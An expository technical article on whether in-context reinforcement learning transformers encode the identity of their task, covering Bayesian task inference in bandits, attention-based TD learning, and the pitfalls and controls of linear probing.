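# Decoding task identity from the contexts of in-context reinforcement learning transformers

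## What does it mean for an agent to work out its task from context?

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error to choose actions that bring reward. The agent's policy, the rule that turns an observation into an action, is usually a neural network, and learning normally means changing that network's weights as experience comes in. In-context reinforcement learning instead trains the network on many tasks and then freezes its weights. On a new task, the network receives a record of what has happened there so far, and it acts better as the record grows. *A Survey of In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (Moeini, Wang and colleagues, 2025) traces the approach back to recurrent networks of 2016. The name comes from *In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation* (Laskin, Wang and colleagues, 2022).

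An agent that improves this way must be getting information about the new task from the record, because nothing else about the agent has changed. It is less obvious whether the network, while it runs, forms a representation of the task that an observer could identify.

### A room with a hidden goal

Dark Room, one of the test environments Laskin and colleagues used, is a very small example of such a problem. The agent stands in a 9 × 9 grid and observes only its own coordinates. It can step left, right, up or down, or stay put. One square is the goal, and the agent gets a reward of 1 whenever it reaches that square and 0 otherwise. After 20 steps the episode ends and the agent goes back to the centre. The goal stays in the same square from one episode to the next but is in a different square in each new task.

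This is a family of 81 tasks, one for each square, all with the same walls and moves. A task is one draw from the family. Its identity is whatever distinguishes it from the others, which here is a pair of coordinates.

The agent can reach at most twenty new squares in twenty steps, so a first episode without reward still leaves about sixty candidates. Suppose that in the second episode it steps onto the square in column 7, row 2, and receives a reward of 1. This identifies the rewarded square, so in every later episode the agent should walk straight there, which takes at most eight steps from the centre. The network's weights don't change, so the agent's switch from wandering to walking straight there is due entirely to the context, the sequence of observations, actions and rewards that the network receives before it acts.

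That context has to reach back past the start of the current episode, or the agent couldn't use what it learned in earlier ones. Laskin and colleagues store it as a queue of the most recent transitions, each the record of one step. In one of their gridworlds, the agent needed two to four episodes of transitions to become nearly optimal, and the first signs of improvement appeared when the queue held roughly one episode.

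### Three ways to train such an agent

Algorithm distillation (AD), introduced by Laskin and colleagues, trains a transformer to predict the actions in the learning histories of ordinary reinforcement learning agents, each of which learned a single task from scratch. The agents improve over each history, so to predict the next action well, the transformer has to predict slightly better actions than those in its context.

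*Supervised Pretraining Can Learn In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Xie and colleagues, 2023) introduced the decision-pretrained transformer (DPT). Given a set of interactions from a task and a query state, DPT learns to predict the optimal action in that state. The actions in those interactions may be no better than random.

DeepMind's Adaptive Agents Team (2023) presented the Adaptive Agent (AdA) in *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space*. The team trained AdA with reinforcement learning to maximise its reward over repeated attempts at the same task in a simulated 3D world, with a memory that persists between attempts. They call each attempt a "trial" and the whole series an "episode", whereas in Dark Room an episode is a single attempt.

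None of these objectives explicitly rewards the network for identifying its task. Any representation of the task that forms does so because it helps the network predict actions or earn reward.

### The parts of the network

A transformer works on a sequence of tokens, each a vector of numbers at one position. Moeini and colleagues describe the usual ways to arrange an agent's experience in these tokens. In a DPT, one context token holds a state, an action, the reward and the next state, while in AD it holds the previous action, its reward and the state that followed. The query token holds the current state, and the experimenter reads the action from the transformer's output at that position.

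The tokens pass through a stack of layers. Each layer adds something to the vector at each position, and the running total is the residual stream. In the notation of Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, with $h_\ell$ for the residual stream after layer $\ell$ and the normalisation steps left out,

$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell).$$

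The MLP, a small feed-forward network, transforms each position separately. Attention is the only route from one position to another. Every position produces three vectors by fixed matrices: a query $q$, a key $k$ and a value $v$. Position $t$ gives position $t'$ a weight that grows with the match between them,

$$A_{t,t'} = \mathrm{softmax}_{t'}\!\left(\frac{q_t \cdot k_{t'}}{\sqrt{d}}\right),$$

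where $d$ is the length of the vectors, and then receives the sum of the values under those weights. (The name is unfortunate. All positions have a query vector, but only one of them is the query token.) In the transformers at issue here attention runs backwards only, from later positions to earlier ones.

In Dark Room, the query token initially contains only the current square. To act well, the network could use a query vector that matches the keys of transitions with a reward of 1. The values from those transitions would then bring the goal's location to the query token, and an MLP could compare it with the current square and pick a direction. This illustrates what the parts can do, but a trained network may well do something different.

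Later tokens do not alter the keys and values of earlier ones, so a program can compute these once and store them in a key-value cache, which grows with every transition. Lee and colleagues put the query state at the front of the sequence. *From Memories to Maps* (Fang and Rajan, 2025) uses its own small DPT, with three layers and 512 numbers per position, and moves the query state to the end, so that past transitions are cached before the model processes it. This makes it easier to look for the task in the context tokens, because their contents cannot depend on the agent's current state.

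A recurrent network has no such store. It keeps only a fixed-size vector, the recurrent state, which it updates at each step from the latest input, $h_t = f(h_{t-1}, x_t)$. That vector must already contain whatever the agent will later need to know about the task. RL², the recurrent agent that both Laskin and colleagues and Lee and colleagues use for comparison, adapts this way. A transformer can instead keep the rewarded transition in its cache and infer the task from it when it needs to choose an action.

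### Reading a variable with a probe

A network's activations are the numbers it computes on the way to its output, and a probe is the standard tool for finding out what information they contain. The experimenter freezes the network, runs it on contexts from many tasks, and saves the activation vector $h$ at a chosen layer and position, together with the true value of the variable of interest, such as the goal's column and row. A second, small model, often linear ($\hat z = Wh + b$), then learns to predict that variable from $h$ alone. If it predicts accurately on unseen data and beats suitable baselines, the variable is decodable at that layer and position. *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning* (2025) reports a typical result. Linear probes on activations deep in a frozen six-layer transformer recovered the subgoals behind the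 behaviour in its input, although the data did not explicitly contain those subgoals.

### Behaviour, decodability and use

When a trained agent walks straight to a hidden goal, we might say that it knows where the goal is. This description combines three claims that need different evidence: that the agent behaves as if it knew the task, that a probe can decode the task from its activations, and that the agent acts as it does because of the information the probe decodes.

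Behaviour is the easiest to establish. Lee and colleagues gave their DPT random data from a 10 × 10 Dark Room, with goals that had not occurred in training. The data had an average total reward of 1.1; the agent averaged 61.5, and when the context contained a step onto the goal, it took a direct path there. Because the weights were frozen and the goal can't be inferred from the current square, this proves that the agent used information about the goal from the context. It doesn't show what form that information took. The network could compute the goal's coordinates, or only a compass direction, or it could find a stored transition near the current square and reuse the action. Several internal mechanisms tend to fit the same behaviour in this way. For example, Moeini and colleagues report a guess that the early recurrent agents matched a new task to similar training tasks and acted as though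 they were in one of those. The guess is based on these agents' poor generalisation to unfamiliar tasks, which many other mechanisms could also explain.

Decodability concerns the activations, and a task can be decodable from a transformer's activations even when the network has done very little to work it out. The token of the rewarded transition contains the goal's square as input, so decoding the goal there shows nothing about what the network does. The query token is a better place to look because it starts with only the current state, so any information about the goal that it contains in a later layer must have arrived through attention.

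A probe can succeed on a variable that plays no part in the decision. Fang and Rajan trained linear decoders to predict the value of the current state, meaning the reward an optimal agent could expect from that state onward. In their gridworlds, the decoders were highly accurate on held-out tasks. They were even more accurate when value was redefined using straight-line distance to the goal, which ignores that the agent can only move in four directions. Fang and Rajan conclude that the network encodes geometry, which correlates with value, and that it does not choose actions by moving toward higher-value states. The inference is reasonable, but it rests on comparing decoding accuracies, not on removing the value signal and checking whether the agent's behavior changes.

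Taking the signal away is what a claim of use requires. Barez and colleagues describe two such tests. Amnesic probing takes the direction $w$ that a probe has found and deletes the activation's component along it,

$$\tilde h = h - \frac{h^\top w}{\lVert w \rVert^2}\, w,$$

and then lets the network carry on. If the agent no longer finds the goal, the deleted information probably mattered, provided that the deletion did not damage something else as well. If the agent still finds it, not much follows, because a second copy elsewhere may be enough.

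Activation patching instead copies information from one run into another. In Dark Room, the experimenter would record one run with the goal in the top left corner and another with the goal in the bottom right, then take the part of the first run's activation that the probe reads and copy it into the second run. If the agent in the second run then heads for the top left, it is using what the probe reads.

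Fang and Rajan used a third kind of intervention, blocking the query token's attention to selected context tokens. In the gridworld, the agent's decisions got worse when they blocked second-layer attention to tokens near the current state or near the goal. This shows that the network needs those tokens at that layer, but each token holds several pieces of information, and the experiment does not show which of them the network needs. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) make the general point in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* that an intervention can prove a component matters without showing what it does.

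A successful probe is weak evidence that a network uses the information it decodes, and a failed probe is weak evidence that the network lacks the information. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports examples of both problems in transformers that count objects in images. In the last layer, probes decoded the count from the object tokens with high accuracy, but patching those tokens did not change the answer. In the middle layers, patching flipped the answer even though probes recovered little about the count.

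### What there is to decode

In Dark Room, the reward distinguishes one task from another. Tasks can also differ in their dynamics (how actions change the world) or their observations (how the world appears to the agent).

Many standard test families vary the reward, often only its location. In Lee and colleagues' Miniworld task, the agent has to find the right one of four coloured boxes. *In-Context Reinforcement Learning From Suboptimal Historical Data* (2026) uses Dark Room, along with tasks in which the agent searches for a box of a particular colour, places an object at a goal position that differs between tasks, or runs at a target velocity. Meta-World is somewhat richer, with 50 families of robot-arm tasks. *Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2026) masks the goal in the observation, so the agent has to infer both the family and the goal from interaction.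 The scale of the rewards can still reveal the family, so version 2 of the benchmark made that scale more uniform.

Such families suit probing because the right answer is a label or a couple of numbers. But they are a narrow sample, and a network that tracks a point on a grid might still fail to represent an unfamiliar law of motion.

In some task families, the dynamics vary. *MATE* (2026) includes two of these, Walker-Param and Hopper-Param, along with two in which the reward varies. *Scalable In-Context Q-Learning* (2025) uses a simulated robot whose mass, inertia, damping and friction change between tasks. In AdA's world, hidden rules make objects vanish and others appear when, for instance, a yellow sphere comes near a black cube. AdA receives a description of its goal, so much of what it has to discover concerns these rules. In Fang and Rajan's gridworlds, both the observations and the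 reward's location vary. The agent sees each square as a vector of ten random numbers, new in every task, and has to work out which square is which.

An agent may not need its context even when the dynamics vary. In *When Does Dynamics Randomization Test Context Inference?*, Smirnov, Ennadir and colleagues (2026) built a gridworld with a hidden wind and measured how much knowing the wind improved a prediction of the next state when the current state and action were already known. The gain was 0.871 nats (a unit of information) when averaged evenly over the interior of the grid and all winds, but only 0.077 over the states the agent actually visited. The wind had blown the agent against one wall or another, so its position already indicated the wind, and a probe on the current state's token could have read the wind there even if the network had inferred nothing from the past. When they moved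 the agent to a random square every two steps, the gain rose to 0.723. These measurements used random actions, and a trained policy would visit other states, so the gain needs to be measured again for each agent.

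## What would an ideal learner keep track of?

"The task" is too vague a target for a probe. After a few interactions, a network could encode a best guess at which task it faces, its confidence in that guess, a tally of the evidence so far, or only the next action. One of these can change while another stays the same, even in a problem small enough to solve by hand.

A bandit is a task without states in which the agent repeatedly pulls one of several arms, and each pull gives a reward of 1 or 0. Suppose that in bandit A, arm 1 gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.8 and arm 2 with probability 0.2, and that in bandit B these probabilities are swapped. The agent is equally likely to face either bandit and can infer which one it faces only from the results of its pulls.

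### Adding up the evidence

The ideal belief is the Bayesian posterior. It multiplies each task's prior probability by the probability that this task would produce the rewards in the context, then rescales the results so that they sum to 1:

$$p(\tau \mid D_n) = \frac{p(\tau)\prod_{t=1}^{n} p(r_t \mid a_t, \tau)}{\sum_{\tau'} p(\tau')\prod_{t=1}^{n} p(r_t \mid a_t, \tau')}.$$

Here $\tau$ is a task, $D_n$ is a context of $n$ pulls, $a_t$ is the arm at pull $t$ and $r_t$ is the reward. The probabilities of choosing each arm cancel out, as long as the chooser knew nothing about the task beyond the context. If an expert who knew the task chose the arms, those choices would also be evidence about the task. In tasks with states, the product also includes the probability of each transition.

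A payout on arm 1 is four times as likely in A as in B, and so is a failure on arm 2. The other two outcomes are four times as likely in B. Each pull therefore counts as $e_t = +1$ for A or $-1$ for B, and the whole calculation reduces to a sum:

$$\ln\frac{p(A\mid D_n)}{p(B\mid D_n)} = S_n \ln 4, \qquad S_n = \sum_{t=1}^{n} e_t, \qquad p(A\mid D_n) = \frac{1}{1+4^{-S_n}}.$$

Suppose the agent pulls arm 1 three times and two of the pulls pay. The sum is +1, and A has a probability of 0.8. If the agent pulls arm 1 thirty times and twenty of the pulls pay, the sum is +10, and the probability of A is over 0.999999. The evidence averages one third per pull in both contexts, so a learner that kept only the average couldn't tell a reasonable guess from near-certainty. (This is awkward for transformers, since softmax attention computes weighted averages and the network has to get the number of pulls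 from somewhere else.)

The sum is a sufficient statistic. *Is In-Context Reinforcement Learning A Posterior Sampler?* (Chen, Du et al., 2026) defines a statistic as sufficient if, given its value, the distribution of the context doesn't depend on the task. Once the sum is known, the rest of the context, such as the order of the pulls, gives no further information about which bandit this is. The counts of payouts and failures on each arm are also sufficient and so, trivially, is the entire context. In Dark Room, until the agent finds the goal, the set of squares it has visited is sufficient, and the posterior is uniform over the unvisited squares.

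*Meta reinforcement learning as task inference* (2019) explains that if the task is a hidden part of the environment's state, the best action depends only on the current state and the posterior over tasks. An ideal agent therefore needs nothing from its past beyond this posterior. *A Tutorial on Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2023) calls computing the posterior "task inference" and contrasts it with learning a mapping from history to action end to end. AD and DPT are end-to-end methods in this sense.

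End-to-end training may still produce something like a posterior. In *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies*, Ortega, Wang and colleagues (2019) argue that agents with memory, trained across many tasks, become near-optimal by approximating Bayesian inference, and that their memory works as a state machine of sufficient statistics. Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020) tested this idea on prediction and bandit tasks in *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*. The trained agents behaved like Bayes-optimal ones, and one kind of agent could approximately simulate the other, so the similarity extends somewhat beyond behaviour.

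Neither result guarantees that a transformer explicitly represents a posterior. Under the definition Chen and colleagues use, a transformer is a posterior sampler if its action probabilities match those of an agent that draws a task from the posterior and acts on the draw. They point out that a network could meet this definition without inferring the task or maintaining a distribution over tasks. So even if a DPT did sample from the posterior, as theory predicts under idealised assumptions, we would still have to examine its activations to find out whether it represents that posterior.

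### Labels, beliefs and best arms

The label, A or B, is a fact about the environment, and no computation can recover it with certainty from a context consistent with both. An ideal learner names the right bandit 80% of the time after one pull and 89.6% of the time after three. A probe that reaches 89.6% after three pulls is therefore as accurate as the context allows. That accuracy doesn't show that the network holds a graded belief, because the best guess requires only the sign of the sum.

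In this family the belief and the sum determine each other, but they are related nonlinearly. Between +5 and +10 the sum doubles, while the probability of A rises by less than 0.001. If an activation contains the sum as a linear component, a linear probe can recover it. A logistic probe trained on the labels A and B can also convert the sum into exactly the right probabilities. But the probe applies the logistic function, so its well-calibrated output is no evidence that the network computes probabilities itself.

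If the family contains only A and B, identifying the best arm also identifies the task. This stops being true when we add bandit C, whose arm 1 gives a reward with probability 0.8 and arm 2 with probability 0.5, because arm 1 is the best arm in both A and C. Suppose that all three bandits are equally likely at the start and that sixteen of twenty pulls of arm 1 have given a reward, which all but rules out B. The probability of A is then 0.87 if two of ten pulls of arm 2 have given a reward, and the probability of C is 0.90 if five of the ten have.

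A DPT is trained only on the label of the best arm, so once B is ruled out, its training objective gives it no reason to distinguish A from C. It needs a decision-relevant grouping that separates B from A and C. If an experimenter cannot decode A against C from such a network, that does not show that the network chooses arms poorly.

With C in the family, the old sum is no longer sufficient while B is still possible. A payout on arm 1 and a failure on arm 2 both add 1 to the sum. But on the first pull, the payout gives A and C a probability of 0.44 each, while the failure gives A 0.53 and C 0.33. The probability that arm 1 is best is 0.89 after the payout and 0.87 after the failure. To compute these probabilities correctly, a network has to weigh arm 2's record separately under A and under C, even though its output merges them. The distinction between A and C could therefore appear in the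 middle layers and fade towards the output.

A small change in the training target can alter what the network has to represent. Chen and colleagues built variants of DPT that predict rewards as well as actions. In the three-bandit family, a network that predicts the best arm and its reward could still merge A and C, because the same arm is best in both and its reward is 0.8 in both. A network that predicts the next reward in the context, whichever arm it comes from, would have to keep A and C separate.

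### Learning values without a task

A very different learner would ignore the family altogether. It keeps one payout estimate per arm, $Q(a)$, and after each pull moves the estimate a little towards the reward, $Q(a) \leftarrow Q(a) + \alpha\,(r - Q(a))$, where $\alpha$ is a step size. When tasks have states, the estimate $v(s)$ covers all future reward from state $s$, with later rewards discounted by a factor $\gamma$ per step. The learner corrects it by the temporal-difference (TD) error,

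$$\delta = r + \gamma\, v(s') - v(s),$$

which compares the old estimate with the reward just received plus the estimate for the next state $s'$. No task label or posterior appears anywhere.

*Convergence and Emergence of In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Chain of Thought* (Xie, Chandra and colleagues, 2026) argues that the network probably runs a reinforcement learning algorithm as it processes its context. In-context agents often keep improving on tasks that differ a good deal from their training tasks, which is hard to explain if they are only recalling those tasks. This evidence is suggestive, but the agents could instead be maintaining a belief over continuous parameters, such as a goal's coordinates, which also covers tasks that never occurred in training.

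Tasks outside the family are a sharper test. Suppose an agent that considers only tasks A and B possible faces a bandit that pays 0.6 on arm 1 and 0.9 on arm 2. If it starts on arm 1, the pulls favour A by 0.2 on average, so it can become more and more certain of A without ever trying arm 2. A value learner that samples both arms will find that arm 2 is better.

### Transformers that run a learning rule

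Several papers from 2026 prove that attention can carry out such updates. In the construction of Xie and colleagues, each context token holds the features $x_j$ of a state, the discounted features $\gamma x_{j+1}$ of the next state and the reward $R_{j+1}$. A last token holds weights $w_k$, which turn features into a value estimate, $v(s) = x(s)^\top w_k$. The authors choose the attention matrices so that the match between the last token and context token $j$ is exactly the TD error,

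$$\delta_j = R_{j+1} + \gamma x_{j+1}^\top w_k - x_j^\top w_k,$$

and so that the information sent back is $\alpha x_j$. Averaging over the $n$ transitions then gives one round of TD learning on the whole context,

$$w_{k+1} = w_k + \frac{\alpha}{n}\sum_{j=0}^{n-1} \delta_j\, x_j.$$

The network appends $w_{k+1}$ to its own input as a new token and repeats. The error shrinks geometrically to a floor that depends on the context length. The proof needs linear attention, which has no softmax. An ordinary attention layer couldn't use this particular trick because TD errors are often negative and softmax weights never are.

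*Beyond Linear Attention*, by Xie, Chen and colleagues (2026), restores the softmax. Attention weights now reflect the similarity between states, the values carry the TD errors, and two extra rows in each token serve as memory. Each layer performs one update. To prove convergence, they assume that the context visits every state and that each state places more than $(1+\gamma)/2$ of its attention on its own occurrences, which is over 95% for a discount factor of 0.9. They also trained a three-layer version with shared weights on small random value-estimation problems, and it learned the right signs, positive for the reward and the next state's value and negative for the current state's value. However, they had blocked in advance any weights that would let the network overwrite its features and rewards.

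Both of these constructions only estimate how good a fixed policy is. *Transformers Provably Implement In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Policy Improvement* (Liang and Lai, 2026) partly addresses how to choose better actions. One block of linear attention takes the current value weights and a window of transitions and returns the weights that SARSA, a TD method for state-action pairs, would produce. An outer program uses the new weights to choose actions, collects another window, and feeds both the weights and the window back into the block. On 100 unseen random tasks, with nine states and four actions each, the trained block closely tracked the textbook update. A second version also updates a policy. *From Policy Evaluation to Off-Policy Control* (Mo, Zhao and Kong, 2026) extends the approach to Q-learning, which can improve on the policy that gathered the data because its update assumes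 the best next action, whatever the agent actually did. A first layer approximates that choice with softmax attention over the possible next actions, and a second layer applies the update. The trained network agreed with Q-learning on the best action almost every time.

These results show what attention can do, but not what AD or DPT transformers do, because the training setups are very different. Liang and Lai, like Mo and colleagues, put the current value weights into the prompt and trained the network to reproduce the next update, so the algorithm was already in the training data. Mo and colleagues also prescribed which tokens may attend to which. Both papers prove that training converges to the intended update rule, but only for training that starts close to the solution. When Liang and Lai replaced some pre-computed quantities in the prompt of their policy-updating version with raw features,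 the network no longer recovered the exact policy update. A DPT, by contrast, gets only raw transitions and has to produce an action, with no value weights in its input and no outer program to apply them.

### Temporal-difference signals in Llama

The best evidence of this kind from activations comes from Llama 3 70B, a language model that was not trained for reinforcement learning. *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models* (Demircan, Saanum et al., 2025) gave Llama small decision problems as text. In one, Llama chose Left or Right to reach one of two states, then chose again to end the episode and collect points. Each of 100 runs had 30 episodes, the first seven with random actions. Llama did significantly better than chance and often found the best policy, while the 8B version stayed near chance. Q-learning fitted Llama's choices better than a learner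 that estimates only immediate reward, and far better than a model that repeats past actions. None of these three models infers a task from a family of tasks, so the comparison is not evidence against task inference.

The researchers trained a sparse autoencoder for each of Llama's 80 layers. A sparse autoencoder is a network that reconstructs activations from a set of features, only a few of which are active at once. In layer 34 they found a feature whose activity correlated at 0.58 with the TD error of the fitted Q-learner. The feature's activity jumped when they changed the rewards or the transitions partway through a run. They then lesioned the feature by setting it to zero before each choice. Llama earned less, and its choices looked less like Q-learning. Zeroing the feature least correlated with the TD error did not make Llama's choices less like Q-learning. When they multiplied the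 TD feature by −10 instead, the correlations with values and TD errors in later layers also dropped.

In a second problem, Llama predicted the moves of Q-learning agents in a 5 × 5 grid. It predicted them better with the true rewards in the prompt than with random ones, so it was using the rewards and not just copying sequences. Lesioning four features, each with a correlation of at least 0.75 with the TD error, made Llama's predictions significantly worse, while control lesions barely affected them.

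The lesions make this much stronger evidence than decoding alone, although the control was easy to pass. A feature with no relation to the TD error may do very little in these problems, so a harder control would remove one that is just as active but tracks something else. The two-choice problem also has a confound, because its rewards and transitions were deterministic. Once Llama has seen the reward on each path, prediction errors and changes of belief about the task both disappear, and both return when the experimenters change the rules. A feature that tracked changes of belief would probably look much like one that tracked the TD error.

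A third experiment separates the accounts better. Llama read a random walk on a hidden graph, with no rewards, and predicted the next node. TD learning can build a successor representation, a record of how often the walk from each node will soon visit every other node. The alternative is to count transitions. Llama's features correlated more strongly with the successor representation than with the matrix of transition probabilities (0.62 against 0.49). The difference was larger for the two learning signals, at 0.60 for the TD error and 0.18 for surprise at the next node. Lesioning the best TD feature cut Llama's accuracy from 24.3% to 18.9%. The nodes that connect one cluster of the graph to another were also linearly decodable from about layer 20, although predicting the next node doesn't require identifying them. A learner without a task label can apparently still make the structure of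 its environment decodable.

This may not carry over to agents trained on a family of tasks. Llama was not trained on a narrow family of such graphs, so it had no useful prior over them. In Dark Room or a family of bandits, a useful prior over the tasks greatly reduces the exploration an agent needs, and the agent has ample opportunity to learn one during training.

### Where the predictions differ

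The two contexts from the start of the bandit example distinguish a learner that infers the task from one that learns values directly. The value learner in the table estimates each arm's value as its average payout.

| Quantity | 3 pulls of arm 1, 2 paid | 30 pulls of arm 1, 20 paid |
|---|---|---|
| Best guess at the task | A | A |
| Sum of evidence | +1 | +10 |
| Probability of A | 0.80 | over 0.999999 |
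| Expected payout of arm 2, from the belief | 0.32 | 0.20 |
| Value learner's estimate for arm 1 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Value learner's estimate for arm 2 | starting value | starting value |

If the network infers the task, a probe should find a quantity that grows with the length of the context even when the payout rate stays the same. If it learns values by averaging, as the TD constructions do, the decoded estimate for arm 1 should be the same in both contexts. Arm 2 provides a stronger test because the agent has never pulled it, so only a learner that uses the relationship between the two arms can revise its estimate for arm 2.

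Finding a value in the activations does little alone to show whether the model tracks values or beliefs about the task. In the family of A and B, the expected payout of arm 1 is $0.2 + 0.6\,p(A \mid D_n)$, so a probe that decodes the belief also decodes the value. The change in activations after an unexpected failure is more informative. If the next pull of arm 1 fails, the value learner's prediction error is −0.67 in both contexts, but the ideal learner's belief in A falls from 0.8 to 0.5 after the short context and by less than 0.00001 after the long one.

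Bandit C complicates probing for the task label. A value learner that has pulled arm 2 often enough will estimate the arm's value at about 0.2 in A and 0.5 in C, so a probe could tell the two bandits apart from those estimates alone. A DPT that infers only which arm is best may not separate the two bandits at all. If so, the task label would be easier to decode from the value learner, even though it never inferred a task.

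## How is task identity read from activations, and what can mislead the reading?

Before fitting a probe, an experimenter has to choose whether it should predict a task label, a belief, a sum of evidence or the best arm. For example, a probe could predict the goal's column and row from the activations of a DPT trained on Dark Room.

### From contexts to a score

The next step is to collect contexts from many tasks. Fang and Rajan generated theirs using a random walk with a few heuristics that imitate how animals explore. The contexts are then cut to several lengths, and the query token's activation is saved after each layer. Training a separate probe for each combination of layer and length shows at which layer, and after how much context, the task information appears. Three layers and ten lengths require thirty probes.

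If the target is one of several labels, a linear probe turns the activation $h$ into a probability for each label. Training minimises the cross-entropy over $N$ contexts with true labels $y_i$:

$$\hat p(h) = \mathrm{softmax}(Wh + b), \qquad L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln \hat p_{y_i}(h_i).$$

*The Kinetics of Reasoning* (2025) uses this probe at every layer of a transformer that solves reasoning problems. If the target is a set of numbers $z$, such as the goal's coordinates, the probe's output $\hat z(h) = Wh + b$ needs no softmax, and training minimises the squared error:

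$$L = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \lVert \hat z(h_i) - z_i \rVert^2.$$

A small nonlinear probe replaces $Wh$ with $W_2\, g(W_1 h)$, where $g$ sets negative numbers to zero.

The best of thirty probes will score well partly by luck. To guard against this, *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) fits a linear probe at every candidate layer and position of a language model, but runs only the selected probe on the test data, and only once. A single checkpoint can also be unrepresentative. In *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning*, linear probes for subgoals became less accurate once the transformer had trained for more than 100,000 steps.

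### New contexts and new tasks

Test data can be held out from a probe without being held out from the transformer. *Capability and Interpretability of Transformers on Multi-task Recurrence* (2026) fits probes that tell which of two rules produced a sequence of numbers, with 1,000 sequences per rule for fitting and another 1,000 for testing. The paper states that these test sequences are held out only from the probe. The transformer may have trained on them, and they may overlap with the sequences used for fitting. A high score therefore shows that the probe works on more data of the same kind, but not whether it would work on sequences from a third rule.

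To test whether a representation extends to new tasks, the experimenter has to hold out some tasks. In Dark Room, this could mean excluding 16 of the 81 goals from both the transformer's training and the probe's. A classifier trained on the other 65 goals can't be used for this test, because it has no outputs for the held-out goals.

A regression onto column and row doesn't have this problem, since it can output (7, 2) even if no training goal was there. It is also a harder test, because it succeeds on new goals only if their activations fit the pattern of the old ones, while a classifier can succeed on 65 unrelated clusters of activations. Separate classifiers for the column and the row would also work if every column and every row occurs among the training goals. Task families without shared parameters are harder to handle, because the experimenter has to find some property that old and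 new tasks have in common, such as which object disappears on contact.

### When the probe does the inferring

The main difficulty is that the context already contains the evidence of the task. A strong enough probe that reads all the context tokens could find the rewarded transition and extract the goal from it, which is what the DPT has to do. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) makes the general point that if the activations preserve the whole input, a sufficiently expressive probe with enough data can learn any task from them.

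Reading only the query token helps less than one might expect, because a linear probe can identify the task there even in an untrained network. An example is the two-bandit family with three pulls of arm 1. A transformer with small random weights attends to all positions about equally, so its query token receives something close to the average payout. The probe can name the likelier bandit by putting a threshold at one half, and it will be as accurate as an ideal observer as long as no single pull gets half of the attention or more.

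An untrained copy of the network and the same probe on the raw inputs are therefore both essential baselines. The right raw-input probe depends on the problem. Suppose the agent pulls once, on an arm chosen by a coin flip. A payout on arm 1 is evidence for bandit A, and a payout on arm 2 is evidence for bandit B, so neither the arm nor the reward is informative alone. A linear probe on the arm and reward stays at chance, while a probe with a hidden layer can reach 80%. If a linear probe on the trained network's query token also reaches 80%, the network has combined the arm with the reward. That would be a real finding unless the untrained network does the same, which is possible because random MLPs also mix their inputs.

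Hewitt and Liang's remedy is the control task. They probed ELMo, a recurrent language model, for parts of speech. For the control, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag that stayed the same wherever the word occurred, so a probe could learn the tags only by memorising them. They defined selectivity as the probe's accuracy on the real tags minus its accuracy on the random ones.

| Activations | Probe | Real tags (%) | Random tags (%) | Selectivity |
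|---|---|---|---|---|
| ELMo, first layer | linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| ELMo, first layer | 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| ELMo, first layer | 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |
| ELMo, second layer | linear | 96.6 | 65.2 | 31.4 |
| untrained network on ELMo's word vectors | linear | 96.3 | 75.7 | 20.6 |

All five have similar accuracy, and ELMo's second layer is barely more accurate than an untrained network. They differ in selectivity, which also shows that much of the large nonlinear probe's success comes from its capacity to memorise. Shrinking the hidden layer, penalising large weights and reducing the training data all made probes more selective at some settings. Dropout, which randomly switches off units during training and was the most popular remedy at the time, did not reliably do so.

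### Which variable gets the random labels?

The method does not transfer directly to task identity. In Dark Room, the obvious control would give each goal square a random label, but a probe could easily learn those labels from a network that represents the goals clearly. The control score would therefore be high exactly when the network encodes the goal. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found a related problem in language models, where control accuracy dropped substantially if the model was randomly initialised. Control accuracy therefore depended on the activations as well as on the probe. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that giving each word a random tag creates an unnatural problem, which a pure memoriser solves best.

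It makes more sense to assign the random labels to whatever the probe might be detecting by mistake. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) does this for probes that predict success or failure from a language model's hidden states at different positions in its reasoning. Success rates differ between positions, so a probe could score well by detecting the position. One control gives each position a fixed random label, and the other shuffles the true labels among the states at the same position. All 50 probes in the main analysis beat the shuffled control, by an average of 0.284 for one model and 0.263 for the other, on a scale where chance is 0.5 and perfect separation is 1.

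In Dark Room, the likely confound is the agent's current square. The experimenter can test for this by shuffling the true goals among contexts with the same current square and fitting the probe again. If the score doesn't drop, the probe was relying on the square.

*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) offers an alternative to tuning the probe's size by hand. It measures how many bits it takes to send the labels to someone who already has the activations, including the bits needed to learn the probe, so a probe that needs a lot of data or complicated weights scores worse even if it ends up accurate.

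### Linear or nonlinear?

Kamel, Rastogi and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent World Beliefs*, show how hard it is to interpret a gap in accuracy between linear and nonlinear probes. They trained a GPT-2-style model on about two million simulated poker hands. A linear probe identified the rank of a player's hand with about 80% accuracy, and a two-layer probe with about 98%. The model may store the rank in a nonlinear form, but the rank follows from cards in the input, so the two-layer probe may be computing it from those cards. Both the rank and the player's chance of winning were easiest to decode in the early layers, closest to the input, which favours the second explanation. Training a two-layer probe on the raw cards would help to distinguish the two.

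For the chance of winning, the probe's predictions correlated with the simulated values at 0.59, so they account for only about a third of the variance. Kamel and colleagues take this correlation as a sign that the model represents uncertainty about hidden cards. That interpretation would need the same baseline.

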